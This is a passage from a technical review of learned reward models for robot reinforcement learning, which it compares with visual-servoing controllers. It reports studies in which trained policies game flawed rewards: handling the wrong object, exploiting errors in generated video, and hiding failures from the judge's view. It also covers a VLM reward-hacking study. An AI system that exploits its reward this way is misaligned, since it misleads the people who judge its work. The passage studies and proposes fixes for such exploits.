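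Even when the errors are common enough to measure, their average doesn't show which outcomes the model scores wrongly. Suppose a policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, handles the wrong object in 10% and achieves nothing in 80%. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. One reward model scores successes 0.9 and all failures 0.1. Another scores wrong-object failures 1 and everything else correctly. Both have an average error of 0.1. At 1/β = 5, the first model gives a policy that succeeds 86% of the time, while the second gives 49% success and 49% wrong-object failures.

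The experiments and the theorem are therefore compatible. The correlation of 0.83 is a tendency across reward models that ranged from untrained to fully trained, and a difference that large probably affects every kind of error. A lower average error is a reason to expect a better policy, but the theorem shows that it doesn't guarantee one, because the reward model may still have a specific error that training will exploit. Average error is an especially weak guide when choosing between two models with similar averages.

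Limiting the search helps only if the remaining options don't include a common failure with a high score. The successful robot experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues limited it with DSRL, a method that leaves the policy's network unchanged and learns which starting noise to give it. Choosing among 24 fixed noise sets is a similar restriction, yet wrong-object failures took over most completely with it in the drawer task. The limited search therefore doesn't by itself explain why the robot experiments were safe.

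The studies also count different things. Lee and colleagues report success rates, which can't reveal the problem that Luo, Xu and colleagues found.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct measure. The researchers used automatic rewards to train VLMs to answer questions about images or refuse unsafe ones. A stronger VLM then judged whether each answer had exploited the reward. The "newly rewarded failure rate" is the share of exploitative answers among those that scored higher than the model's answer before training. With several rewards, this share was higher than the share among all answers, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from answers that exploited it.

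They conclude that training actively creates failures. The measure is relevant, but it doesn't quite show that on its own because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was also exploitative. A similar calculation is possible for the second drawer layout, where 491 previously ineffective attempts became either successes or wrong-object failures. Of these, 189 (38%) were wrong-object failures, compared with about 20% of all attempts after training.

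How much damage a flawed reward does can depend on how efficiently the training algorithm optimises it. In a deliberately extreme test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised every other answer. Across three model sizes, 48 to 53% of answers were exploitative with the GRPO algorithm and 67 to 68% with RLOO.

### Training inside generated video

Running thousands of attempts on a physical robot is expensive, so some researchers let the policy practise in a video world model instead. This neural network takes camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy acts on the generated images, and a VLM judges the finished video.

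Training can now exploit errors in both the video model and the judge. Suppose that 10% of attempts that would fail in reality succeed in the generated video. Even a judge that labels every video correctly would reward those attempts.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, measured how misleading such videos can be. They ran policies in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator, and in a video model trained partly on LIBERO recordings, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Some of those recordings came from one of the policies, OpenVLA. The researchers added random noise to OpenVLA's movements to make unfamiliar, much worse policies.

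| Policy | Success in the simulator | Estimated from generated video |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (average of four groups of tasks) | 67% | 42% |
| With noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

The estimates ranked the three noise levels correctly. But given a margin of about 15 points on the noisy estimates, a policy that succeeded in 9% of attempts looked about as good as one that succeeded in 67%. GPT-4o rarely mistook a failure for a success in real or simulated videos, so most of the overestimate probably came from the generated images. In some of them, an orange disappeared or one object turned into another.

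This pattern is worrying for training because a policy that changes also makes movements the video model hasn't seen. Quevedo and colleagues evaluated policies but did not train any.

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in WorldGym, a video model from the same line of work. GPT-4o gave each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The table shows success rates on a physical robot, with 50 trials of this policy on each task.

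| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained in a conventional simulator | Trained in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Performance improved greatly on three of the four tasks, despite any errors the video model and the judge made. Sharma and colleagues warn that policies could exploit unrealistic physics, but they don't report seeing one that did.

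A rare error could still matter because of how their training method uses rewards. It compares attempts in groups of eight, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the eight attempts get a reward, each of the four receives a value of about +0.9. If only one does, it receives about +2.5, and the other seven receive about −0.35 each. The method discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Eight failures therefore have no effect on the policy if all the rewards are correct, but if one failure gets a 1 by mistake, training strongly reinforces that failure. The researchers also removed the KL penalty, so no term in the reward pulled the policy back towards its starting behaviour.

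Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show an attempt in which the gripper grasps an object in the generated video but misses it in reality. They argue that training on such videos encourages a policy to exploit the video model's errors. According to *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), video models follow the robot's movements imprecisely, particularly in attempts that narrowly fail, where a small mistake in the picture changes whether the attempt is judged a success. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains another network to estimate how unreliable each generated attempt is, and gives less weight to the unreliable ones.

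A wrong prediction does not by itself show that the policy is exploiting the error. To show that, researchers would have to replay the policy's movements on a robot at several points during training and check whether the gap between generated and real success grew.

Jiang and colleagues report that training in generated video with an earlier method did not improve a policy on the longest tasks they simulated. The policy, which had seen one demonstration per task, stayed at 13.8% on that group of tasks, although its average over all four groups rose from 40.5% to 50.9%. Their own method, which starts some attempts partway through the task and later retrains the video model on the improved policy's attempts, reached 35.8% on the longest tasks. They attribute the difference to prediction errors that build up over a long video, since each new frame depends on earlier generated ones.

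In visual servoing, the interaction matrix has the role of the video model, because it predicts how the image will change when the camera moves. It can be wrong too, for instance if the software has the wrong depth. For a camera that slides sideways at speed v, a point at depth Z moves in the image at a rate of −v/Z. A controller that assumes a depth of Ẑ commands v = λẐe, so the real error changes as

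ė = −λ(Ẑ/Z) e

If the point is 1 m away and the controller assumes 0.5 m, the error shrinks at half the intended speed but still goes to zero. If the assumed depth is far too large, the camera overshoots and may oscillate. In either case the controller takes a new picture before every correction, so a wrong prediction doesn't change what counts as zero error.

Suppose the controller never takes another picture and relies on its predictions. The initial error is 80 pixels and the focal length is 800 pixels. The controller slides the camera 5 cm, predicts that the error is zero, and stops. The camera needed to move 10 cm, so 40 pixels of error remain.

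A policy that practises only in generated video is in a similar position during training, since both the images and the reward depend on the video model's predictions. On a robot, it receives real images and can correct some mistakes, but it learned its responses from generated ones. Sharma and colleagues recorded about 100 attempts per task on the robot and retrained the video model on them. After more training in the updated model, the policy closed the drawer in 95% of trials, up from 62%.

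## Repairs from visual servoing and their counterparts for learned rewards

Servoing engineers have repaired most of the failures described in the earlier sections, usually by changing what the controller measures. Several of these repairs have counterparts for learned rewards, but the counterparts lack the geometric guarantees.

### More points and more cameras

A fourth image point removes most singular configurations and false poses, though it also makes local minima possible. A second camera adds depth information. In stereo servoing, the controller uses each point's coordinates in both images, so a point contributes four numbers instead of two.

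Those four numbers are never independent, because a point has only three coordinates in space. Chaumette and colleagues give the rank of the interaction matrix as 3 for one point and 5 for two, since the pair of cameras can rotate about the line through two points without changing either image. Controlling all six motions therefore still takes three points, but three points are now enough to identify the pose, because two views give each point's position in space and only one pose fits three positions unless they lie on a line.

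The precision depends on how far apart the cameras are. If two parallel cameras with focal length f are a distance B apart, a point at depth Z appears at horizontal positions that differ by

d = fB/Z

With a focal length of 800 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, a point 50 cm away shifts by 160 pixels between the two images. Moving the point 1 cm closer adds about 3 pixels to that shift, but the same movement changes the width of a 2 cm cube in a single image by only about 0.6 pixels. At 2 m, moving the point 1 cm closer adds only 0.2 pixels to the shift, so stereo helps most at close range.

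A reward model can use this information only if it compares the images before it scores them. Two separate scores no longer contain the lines of sight, so averaging them can't recover depth. Consistent with this, Tu and colleagues found that their model was much more accurate when it processed both images together, though they didn't test its effect on a policy. Extra views would do little to fix the wrong-drawer problem, because the camera already shows both drawers clearly.

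### Errors measured in space

Pose-based servoing avoids camera retreat and local minima as long as its pose estimates are perfect. Chaumette and colleagues warn that, in practice, small errors in the measured image points can cause pose errors that significantly affect accuracy and stability. They show two different camera poses from which four points in a plane look almost the same.

Malis, Chaumette and Boudet (1999), in *2½D visual servoing*, combined image and pose errors in one controller. The name refers to the mixture of two-dimensional and three-dimensional quantities. The error has six components:

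e = (x − x*, y − y*, log(Z/Z*), θu)

The first two are the image error of one chosen point, and the third compares the point's depth with its depth at the goal. The last three describe the remaining rotation, as in PBVS.

The controller turns the camera as PBVS does, with ω = −λθu. It then works out how this rotation will move the chosen point and selects a translation that compensates for it while correcting the point's own error:

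v = −L_v⁻¹ (λe_t + L_ω ω)

Here e_t stands for the first three components of the error, and L_v and L_ω describe how translation and rotation change them. L_v is invertible whenever the point is in front of the camera, so the translation has no singular configurations.

In the earlier example, the centred square needs a 160° turn. If the chosen point is the square's centre, it is already in the right place at the right depth, so e_t is zero. Rolling the camera doesn't move a point at the centre of the image, so L_ω ω is also zero. The formula therefore gives no translation, and the camera only rolls. With perfect measurements, the method converges from any starting pose.

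According to Malis and colleagues, it also needs no three-dimensional model of the object. The software compares points on a plane in the current and goal images and computes the homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps one set of points to the other. The homography contains the rotation and the depth ratio Z/Z*. Gans and colleagues describe two drawbacks. Extracting the motion from the homography generally gives several candidates, so the camera has to make an extra movement at the start to provide another view for choosing between them. The translation also depends on just one point, so noise in that point isn't averaged out.

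The method doesn't guarantee that the whole target stays visible, either. In the earlier example of a rectangle that fills most of the image, a pure roll carries two corners out of view at 53°, as it does under PBVS. Chaumette and colleagues mention a variant whose third component keeps all the points in view as far as possible. They also describe a controller that multiplies each point's pixel coordinates by its depth and has no false minima that attract the camera.

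For a learned policy, the counterpart is a reward computed from object poses and sometimes contact. In the stacking task, Luo, Xu and colleagues define true success by the pose of the red target cube, with tolerances of 6 mm in position, 12 mm in height and 20° in tilt. The cube must also touch the block, and not the gripper, during the last three control steps, which excludes a cube held just above the block. The rule refers to the target cube by its identity in the simulator, so stacking the decoy does not count as success.

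On a physical robot, somebody has to measure the poses, and the measurement can itself be a proxy. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a robot arm had to put a lid on a pot. The reference reward checked whether the gripper was within 2.5 cm of its target along each horizontal axis and within 3.5 cm vertically. The robot was already holding the lid, so the gripper's position usually indicated the lid's position. But if the lid had slipped out, an empty gripper in the right place would still have earned the reward.

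### Features that separate roll from approach

Camera retreat happens because rolling and moving forwards both change a point's x and y coordinates. Polar coordinates separate the two. Let ρ be a point's distance from the centre of the image and ψ its direction. Keeping only the forward and roll terms of the equations for ẋ and ẏ gives

ρ̇ = ρ vz/Z, ψ̇ = −ωz

In polar coordinates, moving the camera forwards changes only a point's distance from the image centre, and rolling the camera changes only the point's direction. In the 160° turn, every corner is already at the right distance from the centre, so the controller does not move the camera back. Polar coordinates fail for a point at the exact centre, where the direction is undefined.

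Another remedy keeps the ordinary coordinates. A controller that uses the current interaction matrix moves the camera backwards during a turn, and one that uses the goal matrix moves it forwards. Averaging the two matrices cancels these motions, and according to Chaumette and colleagues, the camera then rolls without any other motion for any turn other than 180°.

Partitioned servoing gives roll and approach their own controllers. In Corke and Hutchinson's version, the roll speed depends on the angle of a line between two image points, and the forward speed depends on σ, the square root of the area that the points enclose. Gans and colleagues changed the rule for the forward speed to use a logarithm:

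vz = k ln(σ*/σ)

The usual matrix method then handles the other four motions, after allowing for the image motion that these two cause. If the target looks half as wide as it should, ln 2 is positive, so the camera moves forwards. Area is an imperfect measure of distance because it also depends on tilt. A square tilted by 60° covers only about half as much of the image as one seen face-on, so the camera initially moves forwards even if it is at the right distance.

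Image moments extend the idea to shapes without clear corners. They are sums over an object's pixels that give properties such as its area, centre and orientation. If the moments are chosen well, each one changes mainly with one kind of camera motion.

A neural network can also learn such features. Felton and colleagues (2023) trained a latent space, the space of a network's internal representations, so that the distance between two images matches the distance between their camera poses. One way to write such a training objective is to minimise

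(‖φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)‖ − d(x₁, x₂))²

where φ is the encoder and d measures how far apart two poses are. This pushes apart images that look similar but come from different poses. It can't separate poses that produce identical images, and the designer has to decide how many degrees of rotation count as much as a centimetre of movement.

Krack and colleagues' reward model also learned from the true state, but it couldn't identify the frame in which an object slipped from the gripper. Even with accurate labels, a network has to learn which visual details distinguish images that should score differently.

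### Switching controllers and planning a path

Gans and Hutchinson switch from PBVS to IBVS when the outermost point gets too far from the centre of the image, and from IBVS to PBVS when the camera gets too far from the object. In their 160° simulation, where neither controller was suitable alone, IBVS first moved the points inwards. The system switched to PBVS once the camera had backed away too far, and the camera reached its goal.

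Switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system, so Gans and Hutchinson had to prove that theirs converges. Their proof uses the fact that PBVS always reduces the rotation error and IBVS never increases it. After a finite number of switches, the remaining rotation is small enough that the image error and the pose error decrease together. The proof assumes that there are no local minima, so switching repairs retreat and lost features but not false minima.

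A path planner can anticipate both problems. It replaces the fixed goal s* with a series of intermediate goals s*(t) from the current image to the goal image. The planner can choose them so that the target stays visible and the arm avoids obstacles and its joint limits. The controller then only has small errors to correct, which makes it less sensitive to mistakes in the interaction matrix. Planning requires good knowledge of the scene and the robot beforehand.

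The nearest equivalent for a learned reward is to divide the task into stages, but this requires detecting when each stage is complete. In the two-stage robot task of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, RoboReward started the second stage at the wrong times, and the robot didn't improve.

### Separate success checks and abstention

Gans and Hutchinson's switch works because it monitors quantities that the active controller isn't minimising. A success check on a learned reward needs the same independence. The check in Robometer's published recipe isn't independent, because Robometer itself produces the probability of success. In the drawer task, the check accepted the wrong drawer more often than the right one.

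Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a separate success classifier for each task. For the drawer task, they used 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, including 91 successes. Some of these attempts came from policies already trained on learned rewards, so the classifier's examples included failures that such training produces. The classifier used visual features from the policy's two cameras. They multiplied the probability of success it gave by Robometer's score.

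The product worked well when training only chose among 24 sets of starting noise. The two runs with the GRPO algorithm had 56 and 52 successes out of 64 and no wrong-object failures, whereas most attempts with Robometer alone had ended in wrong-object failures. But the classifier alone did just as well, with 55 and 53 successes, so it had effectively replaced the learned reward. Every new task would then need its own labels, which learned rewards are meant to avoid.

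Another option is to ignore the model's low-confidence scores. *RARM*, for example, gates its progress reward by confidence. The designer still has to decide what reward to give an attempt when the model is unsure, and both obvious choices have side effects.

In the invented cup example from the section on visibility, a visible failure scores 0.1 and the robot averages 0.42 if it never hides the cup. If training discards every attempt in which the gripper hides the cup, the effect is about the same as giving those attempts the average score, so a robot that has just dropped the cup does better by hiding it than by showing the failure. If these uncertain attempts score 0.1 instead, hiding a failure gains nothing, but training also discourages successes in which the arm happens to block the view. Asking a person to label the uncertain attempts avoids both problems but takes that person's time.

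### Failures made from successful videos

Some repairs have no close equivalent in servoing because they change how the reward model learns or interprets the task. Lee and colleagues used two methods to create failure examples for RoboReward. One of them, counterfactual relabelling, pairs a successful video with an instruction that the robot didn't carry out. This reverses hindsight experience replay, an older technique that treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever the robot achieved.

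Pairing the same video with different instructions forces the model to use the instruction. Suppose one video appears with five instructions whose correct scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model that uses only the video gives the same score each time, so its average absolute error is at least 1.2.

The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had a benchmark error of 1.450 when trained without manufactured failures and 0.845 when trained with them. The Qwen3-VL model it started from had an error of 1.032 before reward training. Training without manufactured failures therefore made the model worse, probably because almost every video outside the RoboArena data then had a score of 5. Relabelled instructions alone didn't bring the error below 1.032, so the training data also had to include clipped videos.

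The benchmark favours this repair because the benchmark itself uses the same two methods. RoboReward-8B was also trained on relabelled instructions, yet in the drawer experiments it still gave almost full marks for opening the middle drawer when the instruction named the top one. Its training data may have contained too few instructions that differ only in which of two similar objects they name.

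The same method could produce such examples. A video of a robot opening the middle drawer could appear once with its own instruction and a score of 5, and again with "open the top drawer" and a score of 1. Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend adding failures of this kind, though the effect of doing so is untested.

### Searching for a better instruction

Demo2Reward, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, leaves the reward model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. The search finishes before the robot starts to learn:

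1. A person or a scripted controller provides a few successful demonstrations, with a label for every frame that records whether the task is complete. The search used three demonstrations per simulated task and ten for the physical robot.
2. A program cuts each demonstration after every frame, so 100 frames produce 100 clips.
3. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, the critic, judges whether each clip shows a completed task, using the current instruction.
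4. A second VLM, the meta-critic, receives the instruction, a labelled demonstration, the critic's error rates and five clips that the critic misjudged. It writes a new instruction.
5. The critic judges all the clips again. The search keeps the new instruction if it improves on the old one.
6. The last two steps repeat 100 times. Ten separate searches run in this way, and the best instruction wins.

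The search compares instructions by

TNR + 0.01 × TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it accepts. TPR has a small weight because false positives damage training much more than false negatives do. But with this weighting, an instruction that makes the critic reject everything scores 1.00, almost as good as the perfect score of 1.01. Searches that reach such an instruction rarely move on to a better one, so the method runs ten searches.

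| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

Policy training improved on this task with the new instruction, even though the critic now misses 93% of the successes (last row). To see why, suppose that the same rates apply to a policy that succeeds once in 100 attempts. About four out of five rewards would go to failures with the original instruction, while the new one would produce few rewards but give none to failures.

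On four simulated MetaWorld tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%. On one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy did almost as well as with the true reward. In the physical lid task, after about 100 attempts, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that with the reference reward based on gripper position.

The instruction for Stick-Pull describes a blue stick as red, and two alternative instructions for closing a box with its cover require the box to be lifted off the table. Policies trained with alternative instructions nevertheless reached similar success rates. The search had found wording that made this critic produce correct outputs for these camera images, whether or not it described the task correctly.

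That makes the instruction another proxy, fitted to very few examples. The error rates in the table come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so they don't show how well an instruction works on new videos. All the unfinished clips also come from attempts that went on to succeed. None shows a robot handling the wrong object, so the search doesn't favor instructions that would catch this error. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* warns that instructions may overfit if visual conditions change, and suggests using demonstrations from several viewpoints.

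### Testing a reward before training

Luo, Xu and colleagues turned their explanation of wrong-object failures into a test with four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation set-ups.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they compete with. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

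As before, the comparison is with all attempts in the drawer task and with stacks of the correct cube in the stacking task.

The prediction was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. Five of the studies used drawer tasks and four used stacking tasks, including two that used the repaired reward described below. The table shows the four drawer studies in which the test predicted a problem. The last column gives the increase in the wrong-object failure rate minus the change under a true completion reward, in percentage points.

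| Reward and layout | Average score, wrong object | Average score, all attempts | Extra wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, first layout | 0.61 | 0.32 | 9.2 |
| RoboReward-8B, first layout | 0.95 | 0.79 | 9.7 |
| Robometer's recipe, first layout | 0.70 | 0.63 | 9.2 |
| Robometer, second layout | 0.70 | 0.34 | 5.3 |

The test predicts the direction of the change but not its size. The gap between the two averages was 0.07 for Robometer's recipe and 0.36 for Robometer in the second layout, but the recipe led to the larger increase. The rewards use different scales, so a small gap can still be a serious problem.

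The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. Without a simulator, a person can label the outcomes by watching the videos. On 120 physical trials of the initial drawer policy, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so the test would have predicted the problem from real footage.

It can only find failures that the initial policy already produces and that somebody has thought to label. If a policy handles the wrong object in 1% of attempts, there is a 30% chance that 120 trials contain no example. A designer who labels only wrong-object failures would also miss other exploits, such as leaving a cup hovering above its saucer.

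### Scoring the scene with other objects put back

Limiting training doesn't solve a problem that the test predicts. In the second drawer layout, stopping early gave fewer wrong-object failures in total, but not fewer per extra success. Policies trained with the separate success classifier moved slightly further from the initial policy than those trained on Robometer, without an increase in wrong-object failures, so the direction in which a policy moved mattered more than the distance.

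Another seemingly natural repair, giving no reward whenever another object moves, made the policy worse when Luo, Xu and colleagues tried it in the drawer task with a limit of 1 mm. The initial policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes it moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, often just by nudging it. The rule therefore removed the reward for almost all of its successes, and after training the policy succeeded only 25 times.

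A third idea is to score the video twice, once with the requested instruction and once with an instruction that names the wrong object, and subtract the second score from the first. This would work if the model matched each instruction to the right drawer. Robometer doesn't, and ranking by the difference put most wrong-object failures above successes.

The repair that worked changes the images. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator state at each of the eight frames that Robometer receives, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its initial pose, and renders the frame again. The robot and the named objects stay where they were in that frame. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. The new images show nothing on the block if the robot stacked the decoy cube, and they show the upper drawer in its initial position if the robot opened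 it.

This reduced the average score of a wrong-object stack from 0.67 to 0.01 in the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69%. To test whether the reset itself was responsible, the researchers also re-rendered the frames without moving anything. The table shows success and wrong-object rates, averaged over the training runs.

| Reward | Stacking: success | Stacking: wrong object | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object |
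|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Rendered again, other objects reset | 82% | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| Rendered again, nothing reset | 8% | 59% | 28% | 26% |

In the drawer task, the re-rendered reward did about as well as true completion. When Luo, Xu and colleagues ran the resulting policies on the physical arm, 10.8% of trials ended in wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%.

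The method needs a simulator because a recorded real scene can't be photographed again with the drawer moved back. An image editor could paint the drawer back, but its errors would affect the reward. A simulator that stores every object's pose could often compute true success directly, but re-rendering saves the designer from writing a success rule for each task. Re-rendering still requires a list of the objects the instruction names, which is simple for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "tidy the table".

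Resetting the other objects also erases any damage to them. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer, the glass is upright again in the images that Robometer scores, and the robot receives the full reward.
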